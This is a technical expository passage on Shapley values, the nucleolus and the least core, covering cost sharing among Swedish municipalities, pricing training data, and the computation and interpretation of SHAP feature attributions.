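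Young and colleagues also consider two variants. The *weak nucleolus* divides each complaint by the number of members in the coalition. The *proportional nucleolus* divides it by the savings the coalition could achieve on its own. The bills, in millions of dollars, are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |
| Nucleolus | 5.967 | 3.667 | 0.967 |
| Weak nucleolus | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
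| Proportional nucleolus | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

All four allocations are in the core. The proportional nucleolus gives B the entire saving, because A and C can save nothing without B. A and C then pay what they would pay alone, so they have no reason either to refuse or to join.

### Eighteen Swedish municipalities

Young and colleagues tried these methods on Skåne, a region in southern Sweden. Several municipalities there had formed the Sydvatten Company to plan their long-term water supply, including an 80-kilometre tunnel from Lake Bolmen. They divided costs by population, but this rule came into question when the tunnel's cost rose sharply and demand grew more slowly than expected. Because the tunnel would not deliver water until the late 1980s, the study took the simpler problem of supplying the extra water that, according to 1970 forecasts, 18 municipalities would need by 1980.

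Eighteen municipalities could form 262,143 coalitions, so Young and colleagues combined them into six groups, based on existing pipes, geography and past associations. This left 63 coalitions. Group M is Malmö and two neighbours, L is the city of Lund, K is Kävlinge and Lomma, and H is the area around Helsingborg. H and M own the region's two lake supply systems. A and T are far from both lakes.

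The next problem was *direct costs*, which a municipality pays whatever it decides about sharing. Pipes within a town are an obvious example. Pumps are harder to classify, because some towns have to pump water up to a local reservoir, and the cost depends on the pressure at which the regional network delivers it. Young and colleagues assumed that this pressure was the same under every plan, which allowed them to leave local distribution out of the cost function. Under the Shapley value and the three versions of the nucleolus, including a direct cost adds it to the bill of the group that incurs it and changes nothing else.

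They then estimated the cheapest way to supply each coalition, from the costs of pipes, pumps, electricity and water treatment. For some coalitions, such as A and K, the cheapest plan was to build separately. All six groups acting alone would pay 108.61 million kronor, and a joint system would cost 83.82 million. Seven methods divide that bill as follows, in millions of kronor:

| Method | A | H | K | L | M | T | H, K and L together |
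|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 | 32.41 |
| Demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 | 30.18 |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 | 29.80 |
| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 | 27.69 |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 25.67 |
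| Weak nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 | 25.53 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 | 24.65 |
| *Stand-alone cost* | *21.95* | *17.08* | *10.91* | *15.88* | *20.81* | *21.98* | *27.26* |

Dividing the cost by population charges M 34.22 million, though M could supply its own water for 20.81 million, and it overcharges H too. Dividing by demand still overcharges M. Both rules leave out how close each group is to a lake and who owns the existing systems.

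The Shapley value charges every group less than its stand-alone cost. But it charges H, K and L a total of 27.69 million, more than the 27.26 million it would cost them to supply themselves. The savings aren't convex, because adding L to a system for H and K costs 4.30 million, while adding it to a system for all five other groups costs 6.40 million. Still, the core contains all three versions of the nucleolus. Under the ordinary nucleolus, every coalition saves at least 1.60 million.

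### Separable costs and remaining benefits

Water engineers in the United States and elsewhere commonly use the *separable costs-remaining benefits* method, or SCRB, to split the cost of reservoirs that serve several purposes. Like some of the Tennessee Valley Authority's methods, it first charges each user its leave-one-out cost, which engineers call its separable cost. It then divides the rest of the cost in proportion to each user's remaining benefit. To calculate a user's remaining benefit, engineers take the smaller of its stand-alone cost and its benefit from the project, then subtract its separable cost.

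For the three towns, the separable costs are 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3 million dollars, which leaves 2.4 million to divide. If each town values its water at more than its stand-alone cost, the remaining benefits are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 million. A therefore pays 5.3 + (1.2/4.0) × 2.4 = 6.02 million, B pays 3.56 million and C pays 1.02 million, all very close to the Shapley shares.

In the Swedish example, SCRB fails the same test as the Shapley value, by a larger margin. H, K and L together pay 29.80 million kronor, 2.54 million more than their stand-alone cost. SCRB uses only the costs of single groups, of all groups but one, and of the full system. With six players, that is 13 of the 63 coalition costs, and as Tijs and Driessen point out, the method ignores the coalitions in between. Adding M to a system that already serves everyone else costs 12.89 million, and adding T costs 14.06 million, for a total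 of 26.95 million. Adding both to a system that serves neither costs more, 34.87 million, because each separate figure assumes that the other group is already connected.

Tijs and Driessen propose a *cost gap* method that also starts from separable costs but takes every coalition into account. With five or more players, its allocation can fall outside the core even when the savings are convex.

### A cost overrun

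The members of a project usually agree on a method before construction, when nobody knows the final cost. Young and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with an overrun of 4 million kronor, keeping the costs of all smaller coalitions the same. This could happen if the extra expense came from something that only the full system needs. Group K's bill changes as follows:

| Method | K's bill before | K's bill after |
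|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.19 | 3.35 |
| Demand | 7.30 | 7.64 |
| SCRB | 5.62 | 5.46 |
| Shapley value | 6.61 | 7.29 |
| Nucleolus | 5.00 | 4.51 |
| Weak nucleolus | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 3.52 | 4.72 |

Under the nucleolus and SCRB, K pays less because the project has become more expensive. Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974 that this can happen with the nucleolus. The overrun adds 4 million to the leave-one-out costs of H and L, so the other groups have a stronger complaint unless H and L pay more. But H, K and L can still supply themselves for 27.26 million, which limits their combined payment. The nucleolus therefore charges H and L more and K less.

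After the overrun the core is empty. H, K and L would together have to pay at least 29.07 million to cover their leave-one-out costs, so any division gives some coalition reason to object. By then, however, construction has probably begun and the alternative systems are hypothetical, so it would be hard to persuade the other municipalities that K deserves a refund because of those systems.

The Shapley value and the weak nucleolus divide an overrun equally, so each group pays 0.67 million more. Young and colleagues consider this unfair when the groups' stakes differ so much. They point out that under the weak nucleolus, a tiny participant that adds nothing to any coalition's costs or savings could have to pay as much of the overrun as its largest neighbour. The proportional nucleolus divides the overrun in proportion to what each group saves by taking part. K receives about 30% of the total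 savings, so it pays about 30% of the overrun.

For this reason, in the 1980 version of their study they call the proportional nucleolus the most attractive of the game-theoretic methods. That judgement seems reasonable for the Swedish figures, where every group saves at least 1.59 million, but it is harder to accept for the three towns, where the method gives A and C nothing.

Lemaire also recommends a proportional nucleolus for dividing costs within an insurance company, partly because splitting one player into several doesn't change the total they pay. In his example, a company in Brussels rents telephone lines for two computer terminals in Liège and one in Namur. A line to Liège costs 800 francs however many terminals it serves, a line to Namur costs 600, and a network serving both cities costs 1,100. Under the Shapley value, Liège pays 650 if the players are the two offices, but its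 terminals pay a total of 700 if the players are the three terminals. Under the proportional nucleolus, Liège pays 629 in both cases.

Lemaire's formula, however, measures complaints in proportion to a coalition's costs instead of its savings. Young and colleagues' version fails this test because it would charge Liège 650 and Namur 450 if the offices were the players, but Liège 500 and Namur 600 if each terminal were a player.

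In the 1982 paper, Young and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting, though they think SCRB may be one of the worst. The right choice depends partly on how reliable the cost and demand figures are. They are not surprised that the municipalities chose to divide costs by population, since the better methods need data that may not exist, and population figures are hard to dispute. Tijs and Driessen don't expect theory to identify a best method either, because no method can satisfy a long enough list of desirable properties.

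### Players that cannot leave

Young and colleagues give two reasons for choosing an allocation in the core. First, groups that pay too much may withdraw. Second, it is unfair for a coalition to pay more than its stand-alone cost, because it is then subsidising everyone else. The fairness argument applies even if a law obliges the towns to share a plant.

Withdrawal can be a risk even inside a company. Lemaire describes an insurer in which one division sent its policies to an outside printer because the insurer's cost allocation made the in-house printing department look more expensive. The division saved money, but the company still had to pay the printing staff, so its total profit fell. The customers of a data centre, whose Shapley shares of peak demand also fall outside the core, could similarly rent their own machines.

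A model's features can't withdraw and don't pay anything, so neither reason applies to them. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, give a different reason for using the least core in explanations. The least core can expose *contextual distractors*, players that help a little in most coalitions but do serious harm in a rare and valuable one.

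In their example, four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and two distractors add 5 each. The useful players also earn a bonus of 60 when all four are present without either distractor. They are therefore worth 100 by themselves, but all six players together are worth only 50.

| Player | Shapley value | Least core, as the solver returned it | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Nucleolus |
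|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| *Largest complaint* | *56* | *30* | *30* | *30* |

The Shapley value gives both distractors positive credit because their harm shows up in only a few joining orders. The nucleolus gives each a negative share and ranks the useful players correctly. All three least-core columns have the same largest complaint, but they would lead to quite different explanations, and one even gives a distractor positive credit. Anyone who reports least-core shares therefore has to report the tie-breaking rule too. Kera and colleagues also found that sampling coalitions made the harmful players harder to identify, even when the useful ones remained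 easy to find.

In this example, the worths of all 64 coalitions already show that the four useful players do twice as well without the distractors, so an analyst who has evaluated them all doesn't need the least core to find the problem.

### Paying for data

Owners of training data can refuse to supply it, so stability seems more relevant to them. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, propose paying them according to the least core, so that groups have as little reason as possible to opt out. If several allocations qualify, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. They say this allocation satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except additivity, which they consider unnecessary because an analyst can define the game on the whole test set from the start. They also cite behavioural research in which the core was better than the Shapley value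 at predicting how people divide payments in markets.

The linear program has one constraint for every coalition, which is too many to list. Yan and Procaccia prove that solving it with a random sample of the constraints satisfies nearly all of them with high probability, and that the sample needs to grow only in proportion to the number of players. A comparable approximation of the nucleolus can require exponentially many coalitions.

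Satisfying nearly all constraints is a weak guarantee for a payment scheme, since one dissatisfied coalition may be enough to break it up. Almost all coalitions in a uniform sample contain about half the players, so the sample might never include a coalition of just two large hospitals, even if they could easily leave together.

The core is also likely to be empty for data, because training data usually has diminishing returns, the opposite of convexity, as Yan and Procaccia note. Suppose each of two hospitals could train a model worth 0.8 alone, and together they could train one worth 0.9. Satisfying both would take 1.6, but they have only 0.9 to divide. The least core gives each hospital 0.45, which is also its Shapley share, and leaves each with a complaint of 0.35. These complaints may be exaggerated because, as with the cartels, a group's worth depends on what outsiders do, and two hospitals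 selling rival models would probably not get 0.8 each.

Yan and Procaccia tested the values by removing the most valuable training points first, which should make accuracy fall quickly. With the same limited number of model evaluations, the least core clearly outperformed the alternatives on artificial data. On photographs of dogs and fish, it did slightly better than the stronger of two Shapley approximations.

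Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments. The least core was again better at finding the most valuable points, though by only about half a percentage point of accuracy on the photographs. On other tasks it was no better than the Shapley approximation, and sometimes worse. When they flipped some labels in a set of emails, the Shapley values detected about 50% more of the errors than the least core did. They also couldn't confirm that the least core assigns a growing share of the value to clean data as the rest becomes noisier.

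Some researchers doubt that stability, meaning that no group would refuse its allocation, matters much in machine learning. Most data points have values close to zero, and many can change rank in a second run, so the values are a poor basis for payment.

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) interprets core payments as the prices a buyer must pay to keep the data available. In its removal tests on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on language models' answers, the points that the Shapley value ranked highest mattered more to the model than those the least core ranked highest. The reverse was true on other datasets, so neither rule is generally better at finding important data.

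In *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) apply the least core to dividing credit among creators whose work an AI system uses when answering a question or making a video. They expect the core to be empty in most cases. If an answer is scored only as right or wrong, the core is non-empty only when at least one creator is indispensable. Their method uses a language model to look for underpaid groups and needed about a tenth as many model calls as the alternatives.

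They also show how sensitive the result can be to errors in the estimated worths. Suppose that ten of twenty creators are all necessary for an answer, and together they are enough. The least core gives the whole payment to those ten. Now suppose the estimate wrongly implies that the other ten would also be enough by themselves. This error affects only about 0.1% of the coalitions, but it transfers half the payment to people who contributed nothing. The Shapley value would transfer the same amount.

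## How the characteristic function sets the cost of computing

The least core and the Shapley value both depend on the worth of every coalition. If a model takes a millisecond to score one coalition, scoring them all takes 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and more than 36 million years for 60. Some characteristic functions have a structure that makes most of this work unnecessary. For the others, analysts have to estimate the shares from a sample of coalitions.

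### What makes exact shares hard to compute

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, computing the shares is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because the shares add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has the shares can work out the average.

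For a linear model, the average output equals the output for the average input. This does not hold for logistic regression, and computing its Shapley values is *#P-hard*. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No such method is known.

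Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared three characteristic functions. When features depend on one another, the results are:

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one decision tree, or a sum of trees | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Majority vote of many trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
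| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on which quantity is divided. The computation remains easy when that quantity is the sum of the trees' outputs, but becomes hard when it is their majority vote. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports a similar difference for some additive models, where dividing a numerical output is fast but dividing a yes-or-no decision is #P-hard.

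These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) calculate upper and lower limits on a network's output for a batch of coalitions at once, and split the batch only if the limits are too far apart. On tabular data, they found exact marginal shares for networks with up to 2²⁵ coalitions. For a network with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, they bounded every share to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. But the method failed to produce tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of coalitions alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

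### Trees, neighbours and best-of-group games

TreeSHAP, the SHAP package's method for tree-based models, works on one leaf at a time. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose one leaf holds the output 12, and the path to it tests three features. The applicant passes only the tests on features 1 and 2, and the reference input passes only the test on feature 3. A mixture of the two inputs reaches the leaf only when features 1 and 2 are known (taken from the applicant) and feature 3 is missing (taken from the reference input).

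Feature 1 therefore adds 12 in one of the six joining orders, when it arrives after feature 2 and before feature 3. Its share from this leaf is 2, and so is feature 2's. Feature 3 removes 12 in the two orders in which it arrives last, so its share is −4. Because Shapley values are additive, summing these shares over leaves and averaging over reference inputs gives the exact marginal shares. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each, and 50 reference inputs, needs 80,000 of these small calculations, regardless of how many features the data have.

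This shortcut doesn't work for conditional expectations, because the likely values of the missing features depend on all the known ones, including those that the path never tests. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no repair to the original TreeSHAP algorithm can make it compute exact conditional shares in polynomial time, unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Shapley values for training data are easier to compute when the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the simplest version, a test case gets the label of the closest training example. Suppose three training examples, from nearest to farthest, have right, wrong and right labels. A coalition is worth 1 if its nearest member has the right label and 0 otherwise. The farthest example adds 1 only if it joins first, so its share is 1/3. The middle one subtracts 1 only if it joins after the farthest and before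 the nearest, so its share is −1/6. The nearest gets the remaining 5/6.

For any number of examples, the farthest gets 1/n if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Working inwards, the shares follow

φᵢ − φᵢ₊₁ = (rightᵢ − rightᵢ₊₁) / i

where i is an example's position from the nearest, and "right" is 1 or 0. Sorting the examples takes most of the time. Jia and colleagues published exact algorithms of this kind in 2019, including for classifiers that consult several neighbours.

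Sorting also suffices for *best-of-group* games such as the runway game and MaxShapley, where only the highest cost or score in a coalition matters.

*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other models in which only a few training points influence each prediction. If ten points matter for a test case, at most 1,024 subsets need a trained model, and the method trains on each useful subset only once, even when several test cases need it. The result is exact if the remaining points do not affect the prediction in any coalition. Checking only the full training set can miss such effects. In the three-example case, the full classifier uses only the nearest example, but the farthest still receives 1/3 from coalitions that lack the other two.

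### Sampling joining orders

When no shortcut exists, the simplest estimator averages marginal contributions over a random sample of joining orders, as Data Shapley does. Like the exact shares, these estimates add up to the total. With 20 features, each order passes through 19 coalitions between the empty one and the grand coalition, so a hundred orders need at most 1,902 evaluations, including those two, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact shares.

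Accuracy improves slowly as more random orders are sampled. Town A's contribution to the water bill varies between 5.3 and 6.5 million dollars depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.54 million. After 100 random orders, the standard error of its estimated share would be about 0.054 million dollars, and halving that error would take 400 orders.

Sampling also creates spurious rankings. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) computes exact values for seven data sources, two of which have equal values. A random sample of orders will usually rank one of the two above the other, and that ranking is meaningless however many orders are sampled.

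### The regression behind KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the 2017 SHAP paper, estimates all the shares together by pretending that the game is additive. It looks for shares φ that make the sum over each coalition's members as close as possible to the coalition's worth. In full, it minimises

Σ w(s) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φᵢ over the members of S) ]²

over all coalitions except the empty and the grand one, while requiring the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weight of a coalition with s of the n players is

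w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the three towns, all six weights are 1/6. The cost of serving A alone pulls A's share towards 6.5 million. The cost of serving B and C pulls it towards 5.3 million, which is what remains of the bill for A. The midpoint is 5.9 million, and the midpoints for B and C are 3.4 and 0.9 million. Together they fall 0.4 million short of the bill, so the best fit adds 0.133 million to each. The results, 6.033, 3.533 and 1.033 million, are the Shapley shares.

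The weights make this work for any number of players. Coalitions that contain both or neither of two players i and j don't affect the difference between the players' fitted shares. The other coalitions give

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S with j) ]

where S runs over the coalitions that contain neither player. This is also the difference between their Shapley values. Once every difference is right, the requirement that the shares add up to the total fixes their level. Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved the equivalence in 1988.

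Fitting the regression to a sample of coalitions reduces the number of evaluations. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes how the software starts with the smallest and largest coalitions, then moves towards the middle sizes. With 20 features, there are 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19, and 380 of size 2 or 18. Adding the empty and grand coalitions makes 422 evaluations. The 420 coalitions in the regression are only 0.04% of those available, but they carry 45% of the total regression weight.

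### More accuracy from the same evaluations

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how KernelSHAP samples coalitions. A *leverage score* measures how much a single observation can influence a regression. They proved that in KernelSHAP's regression the score depends only on the coalition's size, and that sampling by it means choosing every size equally often, whereas KernelSHAP favors small and large coalitions.

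Leverage SHAP is guaranteed to fit the regression nearly as well as using every coalition would, with a number of evaluations roughly proportional to n log n. The accuracy of the resulting shares depends on how close the game is to additive, so some characteristic functions need more evaluations than others.

They tested the methods on eight datasets, with ten evaluations per feature. On data about crime in American communities, the relative error (the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact shares) averaged 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP package and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Much of the improvement over the basic version comes from *paired sampling*, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features.

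*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) explains why pairing helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the worths of coalitions and their complements. If serving A alone and serving B and C together each cost 1 million dollars more, no town's Shapley share would change. Pairing cancels these shared changes.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only the differences. It fits a set of decision trees to the sampled worths to find the most important interactions among players, then includes those interactions in a regression. With roughly 100 evaluations per player, its mean squared errors compare with other methods as follows, taking the error from sampling joining orders as 100:

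| Model to explain | Players | Joining orders | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 100 | 29 | 8 | 11 |
| Cancer data | 30 | 100 | 29 | 273 | 4 |
| Health survey | 79 | 100 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Crime data | 101 | 100 | 28 | 21 | 5 |

RegressionMSR, from 2025, also fits trees to the sampled worths, then corrects for the trees' errors. Another method, which assumes that interactions involve at most four players, was more accurate than OddSHAP on the cancer data. On the image classifier it was less accurate than sampling joining orders, so its accuracy depends on how well the assumption fits the game.

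The estimators above choose coalitions without using the worths already computed. ShapleyOG (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those worths to decide which pair of coalitions to evaluate next. It had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and sometimes needed only half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Choosing the pairs takes time, so OddSHAP is still quicker if an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG does better once it takes a tenth.

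Most of the tests with many players use tree-based models and marginal expectations, because TreeSHAP can compute the exact Shapley values for comparison. Performance may differ with other models or characteristic functions. When Boetius and colleagues used their exact values for neural networks as a benchmark, Leverage SHAP still beat KernelSHAP, but a tree-based version of RegressionMSR had results that varied widely between datasets.

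### An error that more computing cannot reduce

Estimated shares can be wrong because the analyst sampled too few coalitions, because the worth of each coalition is inaccurate, or because the characteristic function doesn't match the question. The third error can occur even when the shares are computed exactly. For the model f(x) = x₁, when both features equal 1 and their correlation is 0.8, feature 1's share is 0.6 under conditional expectations and 1 under marginal ones.

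Suppose an analyst who needs the marginal share runs software that estimates the conditional one. It samples joining orders and estimates each unknown worth by averaging random draws from the correct conditional distribution. The typical errors in feature 1's share are:

| Orders, and draws per worth | From sampling orders | From estimating worths | From using the wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|
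| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.4 |

With more computing, the estimate settles ever more firmly on 0.6. Repeating the calculation would make the analyst more confident without revealing the mistake.

The middle column is optimistic because it assumes a known conditional distribution. In practice, someone has to estimate it from data, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the usual methods as generally biased. If the distribution is badly estimated, drawing more samples from it still converges on the wrong worth. More computation can help fit a better model, but only as far as the data allow.

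The effect of these errors on the shares depends on which coalitions they occur in. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) shows that when errors are spread randomly across coalitions, the error in the shares is, on average, proportional to the average error per coalition. In its worst case, the whole error is in the value of the empty or grand coalition, which changes the total to be divided.

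### What a confidence interval covers

A single run of KernelSHAP doesn't show how far its estimates might be from the exact values. Boetius and colleagues' bounds do, and they are guaranteed to hold rather than just likely to. But the bounds apply to one network and one set of reference inputs, 100 in most of their tests, so they don't cover the error from using that set to represent a whole population.

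Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for the population mean of a feature's absolute or squared share. The shares describe the best possible prediction of the outcome from the features, which nobody knows exactly. Errors in a fitted model used in its place would bias the estimates, so they add correction terms that remove most of this bias. The mean absolute share also needs a smoothing step, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero.

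The intervals are valid for large samples, and they don't apply to the share in any single prediction. They also require that spliced inputs could occur in the real data. A dataset with twelve-year-olds and drivers, but no twelve-year-old drivers, would generally violate this condition, so the intervals may not be valid in the same cases that prompt the objection to marginal expectations.

Whitehouse and colleagues fix the marginal characteristic function in advance, so their intervals don't include uncertainty about that choice. If an outcome is x₁ plus noise, with the same two correlated features, feature 1's mean squared share is 1 under the marginal function and 0.52 under the conditional function. With enough data, a 95% interval would narrow around 1 and exclude 0.52, the correct value under the conditional function.

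### Functions chosen because they are cheap

Convenience has influenced the choice of characteristic function from the start. Van den Broeck and colleagues note that assuming independent features is practical because most learning algorithms produce a predictor but no model of the input distribution. There is also a causal argument for marginal expectations, and an analyst who accepts it loses nothing by using TreeSHAP. But TreeSHAP's exact values don't show what the features reveal about each other. In the f(x) = x₁ example, an analyst who wants to know that would be better served by a rough conditional estimate that is off by 0.05 than by the exact marginal share, which differs from the conditional value by 0.4. In-Run Data Shapley makes a similar compromise for training data, since it avoids retraining by changing the game.

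A baseline that takes little compute can even determine in advance which features get no credit. Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten 2 into 64 squares and replaced missing squares with zeros, which are black in this dataset. They computed exact shares for all 2⁶⁴ coalitions in 34 seconds, because the network's output was constant across many of them. A square that is already black doesn't change when black replaces it, so its share must be zero. But empty space can help to distinguish digits. For example, the gap at the top of an open 4 distinguishes it from a 9, yet this baseline gives the gap no credit even when the shares are computed exactly.

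Some models accept missing values directly. For several of their tests, Rundel and colleagues used TabPFN-3, a model for tabular data that can treat a field as blank. Evaluating each coalition then takes one run of the model, whereas a marginal expectation over 100 reference inputs would take 100. The resulting shares describe how the model responds to blank fields. Using blanks is sensible if applicants sometimes leave fields empty, but it needs a separate justification if they have to fill in the whole form.

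## What attributions have been shown to tell their users

Income's share in a bank's credit score measures its part in the gap between the applicant's score and an average one. It does not measure how the score would change with income, though an applicant who sees a negative share will probably conclude that earning more would have raised the score.

### Does raising the feature raise the output?

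Suppose a model computes a score from a single feature. The applicant's value is 0, and the reference inputs are −2 and 2, which are equally common. With only one player, the share is the score at 0 minus the average score at −2 and 2. Three possible models give these scores:

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Share at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
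| Model B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Model C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The feature's share is +1 in both models A and B, but raising the feature from 0 to 1 raises the score in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C behave identically between −1 and 1, yet the feature's shares in them have opposite signs. The shares depend on the scores at −2 and 2, which don't determine how small changes from 0 affect the score.

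Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It covers attribution methods that satisfy efficiency and a form of additivity. This form of additivity requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP with a baseline or marginal expectations has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

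SHAP with conditional expectations lacks the second property when features are correlated, since it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. The one-feature example above still applies to it, because conditional and marginal expectations are the same when there is only one feature.

The theorem has three further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input.
- Some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
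- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The user sees the share and must decide which of two descriptions, such as "rising" or "falling", fits the model near the input. The user has a lowest probability of answering correctly across all the rising models, and another across all the falling ones. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the share also gives a total of 1, because each probability is 0.5.

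This worst-case result doesn't show how often shares mislead people about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, under a mild condition on the reference inputs, the share and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the reference inputs have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope is 2a − 1 and the share is 0.4a − 1. The signs then differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws.

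### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They recorded whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

On almost every dataset, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted either result little better than random guessing. The plain gradient and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values, because the SHAP software hid groups of pixels while the test changed single pixels.

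The test of direction is also limited, even for the simplest models. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for each unit of income, and an applicant has an income of 3 when the average is 5. The marginal share of income is −4, even though more income would raise the score. Dividing the share by the applicant's distance from the average, −2, gives the correct slope of 2. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted the direction from the share without this division, which would fail for every below-average applicant here. Their test is therefore good evidence against reading a share's sign as advice, but it doesn't show how much a more careful reader could learn from the share.

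### Ways around the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where the division above always works. It also covers only inferences from the attribution at a single input. Someone who plots income's share against income for thousands of applicants has much more information. With a one-feature model, the plot would reproduce the model's whole curve, shifted up or down by a constant.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem does not cover features with only two values, such as a criterion that a trial either applies or drops. The inference is still unsafe, because gains and losses in different coalitions can cancel, as they did in the counterexamples based on logical relevance.

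*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the earlier theorem unsurprising because a simple attribution can't capture a very complicated model. That description is unfair, since models with just two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough to prove the theorem. The paper also proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features as a remedy.

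Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and gradients about differentiable functions in general. Both can become informative if the user already knows that the model belongs to a more restricted class, for example because a bank uses only simple models.

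The most direct way to find out how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never moves by more than L per unit of change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

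and never raise a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. Checking ten features for effects that appear only when they change together takes about 20,000 queries. This approach answers the applicant's question about the model.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all of them thought that the attribution values weren't comparable across methods.

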